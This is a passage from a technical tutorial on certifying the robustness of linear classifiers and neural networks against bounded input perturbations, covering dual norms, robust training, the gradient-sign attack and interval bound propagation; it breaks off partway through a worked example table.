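This follows because multiplying a change by ρ multiplies its effect by ρ, and reversing the change reverses the effect. The spread is therefore ρ‖w‖*. The three most common norms have simple closed forms, shown here with the weights (2, −3, 0.5) from the earlier example:

| Norm that limits the change | Dual norm of w | Worst change | Spread for ρ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
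| Max norm | Sum of the absolute weights | Every input moves by ρ | 5.5 |
| Euclidean norm | Euclidean length of w | Each input moves in proportion to its weight | 3.64 |
| Sum norm | Largest absolute weight | Only the input with the largest absolute weight moves | 3 |

The first row is the absolute-value rule with equal half-widths. The second row holds because w·d is the product of the lengths of w and d and the cosine of the angle between them, and the cosine is largest when d points in the direction of w. In the third row, w·d is at most the largest absolute weight times the total change, and it can reach this limit when the whole change is on the input with that weight.

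The spread falls from row to row because the regions shrink. At the same radius, the max-norm ball contains the Euclidean ball, which contains the sum-norm ball. Göpfert, Göpfert and Hammer (2019) point out in *Adversarial Robustness Curves* that robustness in the max norm therefore implies robustness in the other two at the same radius, but a model that fails in the max norm may still be robust in the others.

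They also give the distance from an input to the boundary w·x + b = 0, which is |w·x + b| divided by the dual norm of w. The dual norm doesn't depend on the input, so for a linear classifier, switching norms multiplies all the distances by the same constant. This is no longer true when the boundary curves. Göpfert and colleagues construct points that are all at Euclidean distance 1 from a parabolic boundary but at different distances in the max norm.

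For linear classifiers, guarantees in two norms also combine to give more than either does alone. Suppose a linear score difference with weights w equals m at x₀ and stays positive over both the max-norm ball of radius 0.1 and the sum-norm ball of radius 2.8 around x₀. Then the sum of the absolute weights is less than m/0.1, and the largest absolute weight is less than m/2.8. The squared Euclidean length of w is at most the product of that sum and that largest weight, so the length is less than m/√0.28. The score difference therefore stays positive over the Euclidean ball of radius √0.28, or about 0.53.

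Croce and Hein derive this result for general norms. They use the fact that an affine classifier that is safe on both balls is also safe on the convex hull of their union, the smallest convex region containing both. If the classifier is not affine, the guarantee covers only the union. In 784 dimensions, Croce and Hein's formula gives a radius of just 0.14 for the largest Euclidean ball inside the union.

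### A limited number of changes

An attacker may be able to alter only a few features, such as entries in a form. Changing feature i by at most its half-width rᵢ moves the function by at most |wᵢ|rᵢ. If the attacker can change any k features, the worst choice is therefore the k with the largest values of |wᵢ|rᵢ, and the spread is the sum of those values.

In the worked example from the previous section, the three contributions were 2, 3 and 1, and the value at the centre was 7. With one permitted change, the spread is 3 and the function ranges from 4 to 10. With two, the spread is 5 and the range is 2 to 12. Three changes give the full box, with a range of 1 to 13. Bertsimas and Sim's budget for uncertain coefficients uses the same idea.

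The region is a union of boxes, one for each choice of k features. With 784 pixels and k = 10, there are more than 10²² boxes, but the calculation only requires sorting 784 numbers.

Features that stay unchanged keep their original value, which is not the centre of the interval after clipping, so feature i contributes wᵢ(uᵢ − xᵢ) to the maximum if its weight is positive and |wᵢ|(xᵢ − lᵢ) if it is negative. A change of category alters two inputs of a one-hot encoding at once, so the program has to count features rather than inputs.

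### Enclosing another region in a box

Software that only handles boxes can still deal with other regions by putting a box around them. This is sound, because a bound that holds over the whole box also holds over any region inside it, but the box gives a larger spread than the region itself.

The smallest box around a Euclidean ball of radius ρ has half-widths ρ. The spread over this box is ρ times the sum of the absolute weights, whereas the true spread over the ball is ρ times the weights' Euclidean length. The ratio of the two ranges from 1, when only one weight is non-zero, to √n, when all n weights have the same magnitude. For 784 equal weights of size a, the box gives 784aρ and the true value is 28aρ, so the box overstates the spread by a factor of 28. For 784 weights drawn at random from a normal distribution with mean 0, the factor is still about 22. For a sum-norm ball, the factor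 can be as high as n.

For one linear function this loss is unnecessary, because the dual norm gives the exact answer just as quickly. The loss is harder to avoid in a neural network. *SDP-CROWN* (Chiu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) explains how it arises in verifiers based on linear relaxations, which enclose each ReLU between linear functions. These verifiers use the Euclidean ball in the last step, when they minimise a linear function of the input. But they construct that function to be valid on the whole box. The corners of the box are √n times as far from the centre as the furthest permitted input, and making the function valid there lowers the bound everywhere.

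SDP-CROWN keeps the slopes of this linear function and recalculates its constant term, requiring the bound to hold only on the ball. For example, the function −max(0, x₁) − max(0, x₂) has a minimum of −√2, or about −1.41, on the disc of radius 1 around zero. The lower bound computed from the box is −x₁/2 − x₂/2 − 1, whose minimum over the disc is about −1.71. SDP-CROWN raises the constant from −1 to about −0.71, which makes the bound's minimum over the disc equal to the true minimum.

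The new constant comes from semidefinite programming, a type of optimisation that can represent links between variables. Earlier semidefinite methods needed on the order of n² parameters for a layer with n units, while SDP-CROWN adds only one parameter per layer. Chiu and colleagues prove an improvement of up to √n for a single ReLU layer and a ball centred at zero. In that case the constant changes from a sum of absolute values to a Euclidean length, just as the dual norm does. For other centres and deeper networks, their evidence is experimental.

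The table shows how many of 200 test images each method could verify, for the largest network and for a small one. CIFAR-10 is a collection of small colour photographs. α-CROWN is a verifier that optimises the slopes of its linear relaxations, and GCP-CROWN adds extra constraints and a search over cases. The Lipschitz product is a much simpler method that multiplies the largest factor by which each layer can stretch a change.

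| Method | CIFAR-10, 2.47 million parameters | MNIST, 90,000 parameters |
|---|---|---|
| α-CROWN | 2.5% | 1.5% |
| GCP-CROWN | 6% | 41% |
| Lipschitz product | 47.5% | 29% |
| SDP-CROWN | 63.5% | 32.5% |
| Upper limit found by attacks | 72.5% | 54% |

The gain on the large network is impressive, but Chiu and colleagues retrained all the networks so that they barely amplify Euclidean changes in the input. This probably explains why even the simple Lipschitz product beats α-CROWN by so much, and it means we can conclude little from these results about networks trained in the ordinary way. On the small MNIST network, GCP-CROWN verified more images than SDP-CROWN but took 173 seconds per image, compared with 2.5 for SDP-CROWN.

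### Correlated features

A box treats inputs as independent, so it overstates the spread when they tend to move together. The change of brightness from the first section is an extreme case, because every pixel changes by the same amount t, between −0.1 and 0.1. The function then changes by t times the sum of the weights, so the spread is 0.1 times the absolute value of that sum. The box gives 0.1 times the sum of the absolute values, which can be far larger if positive and negative weights cancel.

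The same approach works whenever a few independent causes drive many features. We can write x = c + Gz, where each entry of z varies within its own interval around 0 and the matrix G gives the effect of each cause on each feature. Then w·x = w·c + (Gᵀw)·z, which is a linear function of z over a box, so the absolute-value rule gives its exact range.

If only a covariance matrix Σ is available, an ellipsoid is a natural region. It contains the points x for which (x − c)ᵀΣ⁻¹(x − c) is at most ρ², and its spread is ρ√(wᵀΣw). Consider two features with standard deviation 1 and correlation 0.9, and let ρ = 1. The enclosing box has half-widths of 1, so it gives a spread of 2 for both of the following functions:

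- For x₁ + x₂, the true spread is √3.8, or about 1.95, and the box is nearly exact.
- For x₁ − x₂, the true spread is √0.2, or about 0.45, and the box overstates it more than fourfold.

An ellipsoid of this kind suits natural variation. A box is safer against an adversary, who can produce combinations that never occurred in the data.

### A ball intersected with a box

Often two limits apply at once, such as a Euclidean limit on the whole change and a valid range for each pixel. Either limit alone gives a sound bound, and a program can take the smaller one, though the true spread may be smaller still. For example, let w = (4, 3), and suppose the change has a Euclidean length of at most 1, with its first entry between −0.6 and 0.6 and its second between −1 and 1. The Euclidean limit alone gives a bound of 5, and the ranges alone give 5.4. The true spread is 4.8, reached at the change (0.6,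 0.8).

We can find that point by starting with no change and moving in the direction of w. When an input reaches its limit, it stays there while the others continue in proportion to their weights, until the total length reaches ρ or every input with a non-zero weight is at its limit. If the sum norm limits the total change, the allowed change goes first to the inputs with the largest absolute weights, each up to its own limit.

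Chiu and colleagues extend their bound for networks to the intersection of a box with an axis-aligned ellipsoid. This removes corners of the box that lie outside the ellipsoid, and the number of these corners can grow exponentially with the dimension.

### When the weights vary too

So far the weights have been exact numbers, but they may also be uncertain, for example because a phone stores them with fewer digits than the computer that trained them. If the input is fixed and only the weights vary, the absolute-value rule applies with the roles of weights and inputs exchanged, as in the planning problems of the previous section.

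If both vary, the function contains products of two intervals. Wicker and colleagues use an enclosure for whole matrices that corresponds to Rump's multiplication rule. Let the weight matrix have centre A and half-widths R, and let the input have centre c and radius r. The output then differs from Ac by at most

|A|r + R|c| + Rr.

The first term is the familiar spread, and the other two come from the uncertainty in the weights.

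Like Rump's rule, this enclosure can be too wide even for a single product. For example, if a weight lies in [1, 3] and an input in [−1, 2], the centres are 2 and 0.5 and the half-widths are 1 and 1.5. The product of the centres is 1, and the formula gives a half-width of 2 × 1.5 + 1 × 0.5 + 1 × 1.5 = 5, so the computed range is [−4, 6]. The four products of the endpoints are −1, 2, −3 and 6, so the exact range is [−3, 6].

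One end of the computed range is always exact. It is the upper end if the two centres have the same sign, as here, and the lower end if they have opposite signs. Taking the smallest and largest of the four endpoint products gives both ends exactly, and adding up these ranges gives the exact range of w·x + b, provided that all weights and inputs vary independently. The centre-and-radius formula is still attractive because it uses only ordinary matrix products, while the exact method must compare four numbers for every weight.

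Wicker and colleagues certify explanations, specifically the gradient that shows how strongly each input feature affects the result. They need interval weights because computing this gradient requires multiplying quantities that all depend on the uncertain input. They also consider attackers who tamper with the model itself, and let each weight vary by a fraction γ of its size. They say their bounds take as much computation as four forward passes, or ordinary evaluations of the network.

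### Bounding a whole training run

Interval weights can also bound how far altered training data could change a model. In *Abstract Gradient Training*, Sosnin, Wicker and colleagues (2025) compute a box that contains every set of weights that training could produce if someone modified, removed or replaced a limited number of training examples. They assume the starting weights, the order of the examples and settings such as the learning rate stay the same.

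Each training step normally calculates the gradient of the error for a batch of examples, then moves the weights a little in the opposite direction. Abstract Gradient Training does this with intervals. It starts with exact weights. At each step, it bounds the gradient for each example, combines these bounds into an interval for the average gradient, and updates the upper and lower limits of every weight. After training, a check with interval weights can show whether any model in the box would classify a given input differently.

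The combining step uses the same idea as the budget of k changed features. If an attacker can modify up to n examples within given limits, the method calculates how much each modification could add to the gradient and sums the n largest amounts. The bound is loose because the method does this separately for each weight, and the n examples that matter most for one weight are usually not the ones that matter most for another. A limit on the Euclidean size of a modification also becomes a box, with the loss of precision described earlier.

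Sosnin and colleagues estimate that using plain interval arithmetic takes about four times as much computation as the usual forward and backward passes, but they report that the measured overhead is typically below a factor of two.

Loose bounds are a bigger obstacle than running time. Suppose a weight lies in [1, 1.1], its gradient lies in [0.2, 0.5] and the learning rate is 0.1. The new lower limit is 1 − 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.95 and the new upper limit is 1.1 − 0.1 × 0.2 = 1.08, so the width grows from 0.1 to 0.13. This update can never narrow an interval, and wider weight intervals lead to wider gradient intervals in the next step. Sosnin and colleagues found that useful guarantees often require larger batches or fewer passes through the data. They also obtained weaker guarantees for classifiers with many classes than for two-class ones, because the usual error function for many classes has loose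 interval bounds.

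## Checking and training a linear classifier

A two-class linear classifier computes w·x + b and picks one class if the result is positive and the other if it is negative. The absolute-value rule determines exactly whether such a classifier is robust over a box. It also gives the exact worst-case loss on a training example, so a program can train the classifier for robustness directly.

### The check for two classes

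Let the label y be 1 if the correct class is the one with positive values and −1 if it is the other. The score difference is then y(w·x + b), which is positive exactly when the classifier is right. The check has three steps:

1. Compute the score difference at the centre of the box, y(w·c + b).
2. Subtract the spread, |w|·r.
3. Compare the result with zero.

If the result is positive, every input in the box gets the correct class. If it is negative, the worst corner is misclassified and serves as a counterexample. A result of exactly zero means the worst corner lies on the boundary between the classes, which a conservative check counts as a failure.

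Often the more useful question is how large the box can be. If all half-widths equal ε and the centre is a correctly classified input x, the result of the check is

y(w·x + b) − ε(|w₁| + … + |wₙ|).

This falls in a straight line as ε grows and reaches zero at

ε* = |w·x + b| / (|w₁| + … + |wₙ|).

The classifier is robust for every ε below ε*, the safe radius of the input. The point x − ε*·y·sign(w) lies on the boundary, and a slightly longer step in the same direction changes the class.

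For the weights (2, −3, 0.5) and constant 2 from the earlier example, the function's value at the input (1, 0, 6) is 7 and the absolute weights add up to 5.5, so the safe radius is 7/5.5, or about 1.27. The nearest boundary point in the max norm is about (−0.27, 1.27, 4.73). Multiplying all the weights and the constant by 10 would raise the value to 70 but leave the safe radius the same, so a high value alone is not evidence of robustness.

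The formula for ε* does not account for limits on valid inputs. If pixels must stay between 0 and 1, each pixel can move in the harmful direction only until it reaches 0 or 1. Suppose w = (2, 1), b = −0.3 and the input is (0.2, 0.9), which has value 1. The formula gives a safe radius of 1/3. But the first pixel can fall by only 0.2, which lowers the value by 0.4, so the second pixel must lower it by the remaining 0.6. The true safe radius is 0.6. A program can find this radius by sorting the pixels by how far each can move in the harmful direction, then increasing ε from one of these distances to the next until the score difference reaches zero. If it never reaches zero, no valid image changes the class.

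### Several classes

With more than two classes, each class k has its own row of weights wₖ and its own constant bₖ. To check the correct class y against a rival k, one subtracts the rows first and then applies the rule to the result:

(w_y − wₖ)·x + (b_y − bₖ).

It is tempting to bound each score separately and compare the lowest score of the correct class with the highest score of the rival. This is sound but can fail for no good reason. Suppose the correct class has weights (3, 1), the rival has (2, −1), both constants are zero, the input is (1, 1) and ε is 0.5:

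| | Correct class | Rival | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | (3, 1) | (2, −1) | (1, 2) |
| Score at (1, 1) | 4 | 1 | 3 |
| Spread | 2 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Bound | at least 2 | at most 2.5 | at least 1.5 |

The check using separate bounds fails because the correct class's lowest score, 2, is less than the rival's highest, 2.5. But the difference between the two scores is always at least 1.5, which proves that the classifier is robust. The correct class has its lowest score at (0.5, 0.5) and the rival has its highest at (1.5, 0.5). These two scores can't occur together, because the first input would have to be both 0.5 and 1.5.

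The safe radius is 3/3 = 1. The separate bounds subtract the spreads of both rows, so they only work while 4 − 4ε is greater than 1 + 3ε, which holds for ε below 3/7, or about 0.43.

This loss of precision has no upper limit. Adding 10 to every weight in both rows changes both scores by the same amount at every input, so the classifier's decisions don't change. The difference of the rows is still (1, 2) and the safe radius is still 1. But the rows are now (13, 11) and (12, 9), and separate bounds certify a radius of only 3/45, or about 0.07.

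A classifier with K classes needs K − 1 of these checks, and its safe radius is the smallest of the K − 1 results. This radius is still exact, because one input at which any rival wins is a violation. Every rival needs checking, because the runner-up may not be the first to overtake the correct class as ε grows. Suppose a third class has weights (2.5, 0.5) and constant −1. It is the runner-up at (1, 1), with a score of 2, but its weights differ from those of the correct class by only (0.5, 0.5). Its score can't equal the correct class's until ε = 2, whereas the lower-scoring rival's can at ε = 1.

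### The gradient-sign attack

Ordinary linear classifiers on images tend to have a small safe radius because the spread grows with the number of inputs. If n weights have an average magnitude of m, the safe radius is the score difference divided by mn.

Goodfellow and colleagues demonstrated this in 2014 with logistic regression, a linear classifier that converts w·x + b into a probability. They trained it to tell handwritten 3s from 7s in the MNIST dataset. It misclassified 1.6% of the original images, and 99% after they changed every pixel by 0.25 in the worst direction. They considered 0.25 a fair test because most MNIST pixels are either ink or no ink, and people can still read the altered digits easily.

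To find the worst direction, they used what they called the fast gradient sign method. The gradient of the training loss with respect to the input shows how the loss responds to a small change in each pixel. The method moves every pixel by ε in the direction that raises the loss, so the altered image is

x + ε·sign(gradient).

For logistic regression this is exact. The loss depends on the input only through the score difference, and it rises as that difference falls. The gradient is therefore a positive multiple of −yw, and its sign is −y·sign(w), which is the direction to the worst corner. So the 99% is the true worst-case error rate over the box, and the check at the start of this section would have certified the other 1% of the images.

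For a neural network, the gradient describes the loss only near the input, and the slope may change before the edge of the box. For example, suppose the score difference of a small ReLU network is

g(x) = 1 + 0.5x − 4·max(0, x − 0.5).

At x = 0 the slope is 0.5, so with ε = 1 the attack lowers x to −1, where g is still 0.5. But at x = 1, also within the box, g is −0.5 and the network is wrong. A failed gradient-sign attack therefore proves robustness over the box for a two-class linear classifier, but not for a network.

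The attack isn't always exact for a linear classifier with more than two classes either, because the gradient mixes the weight differences for all the rivals and its signs may not give the worst corner for any one of them. Goodfellow and colleagues measured an error of 99.9% for such a classifier on all ten digits, so the true worst-case error is at least that high. The same ε of 0.25 gave an error of 89.4% for a maxout network, a neural network built from piecewise linear units. They took the success of such a crude attack as evidence that networks behave much like linear functions.

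### The worst-case training loss

Robust training minimises the average of the worst loss over the box around each example, instead of the average loss on the examples themselves. Finding that worst loss is hard for a neural network, but the absolute-value rule gives it for a linear model.

Logistic regression uses the loss log(1 + e⁻ᵐ), where m is the score difference y(w·x + b). This loss always falls as m rises, so it is highest where m is lowest. The rule gives the lowest m, and the worst-case loss is

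log(1 + exp(s − y(w·x + b))), where s = ε(|w₁| + … + |wₙ|).

If the half-widths differ, s is |w|·r and the rest of the formula is unchanged. *Provable tradeoffs in adversarially robust classification* (Dobriban, Hassani and colleagues, 2022) states the formula for any decreasing loss and notes that if the loss is also convex, the worst-case loss is a convex function of the weights. Robust training of a linear classifier with such a loss therefore has no poor local minima.

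Least-squares regression predicts a number and uses the squared error as its loss. Let e be the error on the original input. Over the box, the error varies from e − s to e + s, so its largest absolute value is |e| + s. The worst-case loss is

(|e| + s)² = e² + 2|e|s + s².

Ribeiro, Bach and colleagues (2023) use this formula in *Regularization properties of adversarially-trained linear regression*, replacing the sum of absolute weights with the dual norm for other kinds of perturbation. With weights (2, −3, 0.5) and ε = 0.1, s is 0.55, so an error of 1 gives a worst-case loss of 1.55², or about 2.40. Even a perfect prediction has a worst-case loss of 0.55², or about 0.30, because a regression prediction can be too high or too low, but a classifier with a large score difference has a worst-case loss close to zero.

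With several classes, the usual loss is log(1 + Σexp(−dₖ)), where dₖ is the true class's score minus rival class k's. The worst-case loss generally has no such closed form, because the score differences may reach their minimums at different corners of the box. Replacing each dₖ with its lower bound gives a valid upper bound on the worst-case loss, and robust training of deep networks often uses the same substitution.

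### The sign error in the 2014 formula

Goodfellow and colleagues printed the worst-case logistic loss as

log(1 + exp(y(s − w·x − b))).

The printed formula is correct for the label 1. For the label −1 it becomes log(1 + exp(w·x + b − s)), so the spread lowers the loss instead of raising it. Suppose y = −1, w·x + b = −2 and s = 1. The loss without any perturbation is 0.127. The correct worst-case loss is log(1 + e⁻¹) = 0.313, but the printed formula gives log(1 + e⁻³) = 0.049. The worst-case loss cannot be lower than the loss without perturbation, so the printed formula must be wrong for the label −1.

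The mistake comes from the preceding step, which gives the sign of the gradient as −sign(w). This is correct for the label 1, but for the label −1 the gradient's sign is sign(w). Galloway, Tanay and Taylor (2018) pointed out the missing label and gave the correct loss in *Adversarial Training Versus Weight Decay*.

The mistake probably didn't affect the experiment on 3s and 7s, where Goodfellow and colleagues measured an error rate of 99%. An attack that moved every image by −ε·sign(w) would have pushed images of one digit further onto the correct side of the decision boundary, so the error rate could hardly have risen much above one half.

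### Robust loss or weight penalty

The worst-case loss resembles the L1 penalty, a much older technique and a form of weight decay. To stop a model from fitting noise, people often add the penalty λ(|w₁| + … + |wₙ|) to the training loss, where λ sets its strength. Both methods favour weights whose absolute values have a small sum, but robust training puts this sum inside the logarithm instead of adding it to the loss.

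The table compares them for s = 1 and λ = ε, so that the penalty is also 1:

| Score difference | Ordinary loss | Worst-case loss | Ordinary loss plus L1 penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| −5 | 5.007 | 6.002 | 6.007 |
| 0 | 0.693 | 1.313 | 1.693 |
| 2 | 0.127 | 0.313 | 1.127 |
| 10 | 0.00005 | 0.00012 | 1.00005 |

The worst-case loss and the L1-penalized loss are nearly the same for badly misclassified examples. When the score difference is large, the worst-case loss is close to zero, but the L1 penalty still adds 1. The last column is never below the third because the logistic loss rises by at most 1 when the score difference falls by 1.

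Goodfellow and colleagues considered this the most significant difference between the methods. The penalty inside the loss can fade once the model classifies the examples confidently enough, but the L1 penalty always applies. They added that the fading isn't guaranteed, and that robust training worsens the fit of a model that already fits the data poorly.

They expected the L1 penalty to overstate the danger even more with several classes. Like the separate bounds, it treats each score as if an attacker could perturb it independently, although usually no single change to the input is the worst for all of them. Their experimental evidence is limited. They trained maxout networks successfully with perturbations of 0.25. With an L1 penalty on the first layer, even λ = 0.0025 was too strong and left the training error above 5%, while weaker penalties allowed training but brought no benefit.

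Galloway and colleagues objected that this comparison didn't include the logistic regression model from the 3s-and-7s experiment. They ran that comparison themselves, also using the L2 penalty, which is based on the Euclidean length of the weights:

| Training method | Error on original images | Worst-case error at ε = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training, from 2014 | 1.6% | 99% |
| L2 penalty, starting from the difference between the average 3 and the average 7 | 4% | 59% |
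| L2 penalty with λ = 3.25, random start | about 4% | 64% |
| L1 penalty with λ = 3.25, random start | about 4% | 43% |
| Training on gradient-sign examples with ε = 0.25 | about 4% | 29% |

Weight decay alone therefore removed much of the weakness, but it lowered ordinary accuracy by about 2.4 percentage points. Robust training did even better against the box, with about the same ordinary accuracy. The L1 penalty also did better than the L2 penalty, which makes sense because the spread over a box depends on the sum of the absolute weights.

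Galloway and colleagues nevertheless prefer the L2 penalty, because they care about other attacks too. They set a few pixels to 1, choosing those with the largest positive and negative weights. The robustly trained model was soon no better than guessing, while the L2 model's accuracy fell slowly. When an attacker can change only k features, as in the previous section, only the largest weights matter, and a few weights can be large even if the sum of absolute values is small.

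They also dispute that the penalty fades. It can fade only for examples whose score difference is well above the spread, which they argue requires a small ε. In their experiments with ε = 0.25, the loss stayed in its steep region for most of training, where the penalty acts just like an added L1 penalty. Both sides are right about the mathematics, and Goodfellow and colleagues had already stated the condition. An ε of 0.25 is too large for a linear classifier on this task, since even after robust training 29% of the images have a score difference below the spread.

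Their warning that a model may learn to prefer wrong answers when the penalty inside the loss is very large also seems mistaken. A model that minimizes the correct worst-case loss cannot do this. Setting all the weights and the constant to zero gives every example a loss of log 2. Because the loss is convex, any model whose average score difference is below the spread has an average worst-case loss above log 2, which is worse than the all-zero model. Too large an ε therefore leads to a model that ignores its inputs rather than one that is systematically wrong.

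### The best robust linear classifier

A simple statistical model shows which weights robust training should find. Suppose two equally common classes have means μ and −μ, with independent normal noise of standard deviation 1 in each input. For a classifier without a constant, the score difference minus the spread has mean w·μ − ε(|w₁| + … + |wₙ|) and standard deviation equal to the Euclidean length of w. The worst-case error is lowest when the ratio of this mean to the standard deviation is highest.

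Each weight should have the same sign as its entry of μ, since the opposite sign would only lower the mean. The mean is then the sum of all |wᵢ|(|μᵢ| − ε). An input with |μᵢ| ≤ ε cannot raise this sum, so its best weight is zero. For the other inputs, the ratio is highest when each |wᵢ| is proportional to |μᵢ| − ε. The best weights are therefore proportional to the entries of μ after soft-thresholding, which moves each entry towards zero by ε and sets it to zero if |μᵢ| ≤ ε.

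The effect can be large when there are many weak inputs. Let one input have a mean of 1 and let 100 others have a mean of 0.1 each, with ε = 0.2:

| Weights | Ordinary error | Worst-case error |
|---|---|---|
| Proportional to μ | 7.9% | 55.6% |
| Soft-thresholded | 15.9% | 21.2% |

The weak inputs together hold as much information as the strong one, so ignoring them doubles the ordinary error. But an attacker can shift each of them by twice its mean, which turns them into evidence for the wrong class.

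Dobriban and colleagues prove that the soft-thresholded classifier is optimal among linear classifiers, including when one class is more common than the other. In that case, the constant shifts the boundary to favour the common class, and requiring robustness increases the shift. With one input, means of 1 and −1, and a positive class that makes up 20% of the data, the best ordinary threshold is 0.69. The best robust threshold at ε = 0.5 is 1.39, beyond the mean of the positive class. For box perturbations, they prove optimality among all classifiers, including non-linear ones, only when a single entry of μ is non-zero.

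In practice μ is unknown, and error rates are hard to minimise directly because they change in jumps. Dobriban and colleagues show that neither problem is serious in this model. If the classifier has no constant term, minimising the worst-case version of any strictly decreasing loss, such as the logistic loss, gives the same optimal weights. If the loss is the negative score difference and the weights have a Euclidean length of at most 1, the solution for a finite training set is the average of yx over the set, soft-thresholded and then scaled to length 1. This last result doesn't require normally distributed data.

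The trade-off in the table comes partly from the shape of the region. Dobriban and colleagues find that with equally common classes and a Euclidean limit on the change, the ordinary optimal classifier is also the most robust one. Tanner, Vilucchio and colleagues (2024) study ellipsoids in *A High Dimensional Statistical Model for Adversarial Training*. They calculate the exact errors of robustly trained linear classifiers in the limit where the numbers of inputs and examples grow in proportion. In their model, some directions can be defended without reducing ordinary accuracy, but others can't. They assume normally distributed inputs, and their results don't cover boxes.

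If some linear classifier gets every training example right, one can avoid choosing ε in advance and instead look for the classifier whose smallest safe radius over the training examples is as large as possible. Faghri and colleagues revisit a result from robust optimisation that reduces this to the simpler problem of minimising |w₁| + … + |wₙ| while keeping every score difference at 1 or more. The smallest safe radius is then 1 divided by that sum. Replacing each absolute value with a new variable, as in the planning problems above, makes the problem a linear program.

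Minimizing the average worst-case loss at a fixed ε doesn't necessarily find the most robust classifier, because a classifier that gets one example wrong can have a lower average loss if it is more confident on the rest. Faghri and colleagues show that coordinate descent, which changes one weight at a time, approaches the most robust direction for box perturbations without training on perturbed examples. Standard gradient descent approaches the most robust direction for Euclidean perturbations instead. These results hold for the exponential loss, sufficiently small steps and classifiers without a constant term.

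### Robust linear regression

In regression, robust training passes through three stages as ε grows. If there are more weights than examples, many sets of weights usually fit the training data perfectly. Ribeiro and colleagues prove that in the first stage, when ε is at or below a threshold, robust training selects the perfect fit with the smallest sum of absolute weights. This happens because the worst-case loss contains the term 2|e|s, which grows in proportion to the size of the error e. Giving up a perfect fit would allow smaller weights, but below the threshold even a tiny error would add more to the loss than the smaller weights would remove.

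At the other extreme, a large enough ε makes all the weights zero. This happens exactly when ε ≥ maxⱼ |Σᵢ yᵢxᵢⱼ| / Σᵢ |yᵢ|, where xᵢⱼ is input j of example i and yᵢ is the number to predict for that example. With a single training example, the two thresholds are equal. For the inputs (1, 2) and the target 1, both are 2, so robust training switches at ε = 2 from a perfect fit with weights (0, 0.5) directly to weights of zero.

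Between these extremes, robust training behaves much like the Lasso, least-squares regression with an L1 penalty. Ribeiro and colleagues compared the two on records of 442 diabetes patients, using ten variables such as age and blood pressure to predict how the disease progressed. As they varied ε and λ, the two methods produced nearly identical sequences of weights, and both set many weights to exactly zero.

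The right λ for the Lasso depends on the noise level in the data, which is usually unknown. Robust training has an advantage here because the term 2|e|s in the worst-case loss acts like an L1 penalty whose strength is 2ε times the average absolute error, so the penalty adjusts to the noise. Ribeiro and colleagues prove that the ε giving the best error guarantees doesn't depend on the noise level.

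In *Regularization Effect of Fast Gradient Sign Method and its Generalization*, Zuo (2018) found the same automatic scaling in a wider family of models that includes logistic regression. The analysis applies to large samples and an ε that shrinks as the sample grows. Zuo also found that when positive and negative errors don't balance across the inputs, training on gradient-sign examples introduces a bias that the Lasso doesn't have.

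Ribeiro and colleagues also bound how much an attacker can increase the error on new data when a model fits its training data perfectly. Since the training errors are zero, their bound simplifies to the spread, so the root-mean-square error rises by at most ε(|w₁| + … + |wₙ|), where ε is now the attacker's limit. In one of their examples, adding more inputs made the fit with the smallest sum of absolute weights more robust. For the fit whose weights have the smallest Euclidean length, the corresponding bound against box perturbations grows with the square root of the number of inputs.

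## Passing a box through a neural network, and what it costs

For a linear classifier, applying the absolute-value rule once gives the exact worst case. A neural network has many layers of linear functions with non-linear steps in between, so a program applies the rule layer by layer, computing a box for each layer from the box of the layer before. This method, called interval bound propagation (IBP), gives sound bounds and takes about as much computation as running the network twice. The bounds are usually not exact, and there are strong reasons to think that no fast method can be exact for every network.

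### The algorithm

A typical layer multiplies its inputs by a weight matrix W, adds a vector of constants b and applies an activation function, such as the ReLU, to each result. Gowal and colleagues use the centre and radius for the matrix step and the two limits for the activation. The following procedure bounds the score difference between the correct class y and a rival k:

```
input: lower limits l and upper limits u of the input box

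for each layer except the last:
    c = (l + u) / 2              # centre and radius
    r = (u - l) / 2
    c = W c + b                  # the absolute-value rule
    r = |W| r
    l = activation(c - r)        # back to limits
    u = activation(c + r)

c = (l + u) / 2
r = (u - l) / 2
v = (row y of last W) - (row k of last W)
a = (entry y of last b) - (entry k of last b)
return v·c + a - |v|·r
```

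If the result is positive, class k cannot outscore class y anywhere in the box. A full check repeats the last three lines for every other class but runs the loop only once.

Each row of W holds the weights of one unit, so the product |W|r contains the spreads of all the units in the layer. The ReLU, sigmoid and tanh activations never fall as their input rises, so the lowest and highest inputs give the lowest and highest outputs. The program then has to recompute the centre, because applying the activation to the old centre generally gives the wrong point. For example, the ReLU turns the interval [−2, 4], with centre 1, into [0, 4], with centre 2.

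The last lines merge the final layer with the score difference, because bounding the two scores separately can make the check fail even when the prediction cannot change, as it did for linear classifiers. Gowal and colleagues found that this gave a small but consistent improvement, especially for networks with limited capacity.

The returned number is a valid lower bound because each layer's box contains every value that layer can produce. The input box contains all the permitted inputs by definition. If one layer's box contains every value that layer can produce, the matrix and activation steps give a box that contains every value the next layer can produce.

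### Convolution, pooling and normalisation

Image networks contain several other kinds of layer, but most of them are affine, so the same two lines of the procedure handle them.

A **convolution** computes each output from a small patch of the image, using the same few weights (the filter) at every position. It is equivalent to multiplying by a very large, mostly zero matrix, but a program doesn't need to build that matrix. It runs the convolution on the centre as usual, then on the radius with the absolute values of the filter weights and without the constant. With the filter (−1, 2, −1) and a half-width of 0.1 for every pixel, each output away from the border has a half-width of 0.4.

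**Average pooling** replaces each patch with its mean. All its weights are positive, so the new radius is the average of the old radii.

**Batch normalisation** subtracts a mean from each unit, divides by a standard deviation, multiplies by a learned factor and adds a learned constant. After training, all four numbers are fixed, so the layer is affine. The learned factor can be negative, so the radius is multiplied by the factor's absolute value and divided by the standard deviation. During training, the mean and standard deviation often come from the current batch. The output for one image then depends on the other images in the batch, so the simple formula no longer applies.

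**Max-pooling** keeps only the largest value in each patch. It isn't linear, but raising an input never lowers the output, so the program treats it like an activation and takes the largest lower limit and the largest upper limit. Two units with the ranges [0, 3] and [1, 2] give [1, 3]. This is exact if the units vary independently. If they depend on the same inputs, the lower limit can be too low. For example, when x ranges over [−1, 1], so does −x, and pooling gives [−1, 1], even though the larger of x and −x is never negative.

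An activation that both falls and rises needs slightly more care, because it may reach its lowest value inside the interval rather than at an end. For example, the absolute value turns [−1, 2] into [0, 2], although its values at the two ends are 1 and 2.

### A network with two hidden units

A small network shows what can go wrong. It has two inputs, x₁ and x₂, which each vary from −1 to 1, and two hidden units:

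h₁ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) and h₂ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂).

Its score difference is 3 − h₁ − h₂. The input box has centre (0, 0) and radius (1, 1), and the steps of IBP are as follows:

| Quantity | Centre | Radius | Range from IBP | True range |
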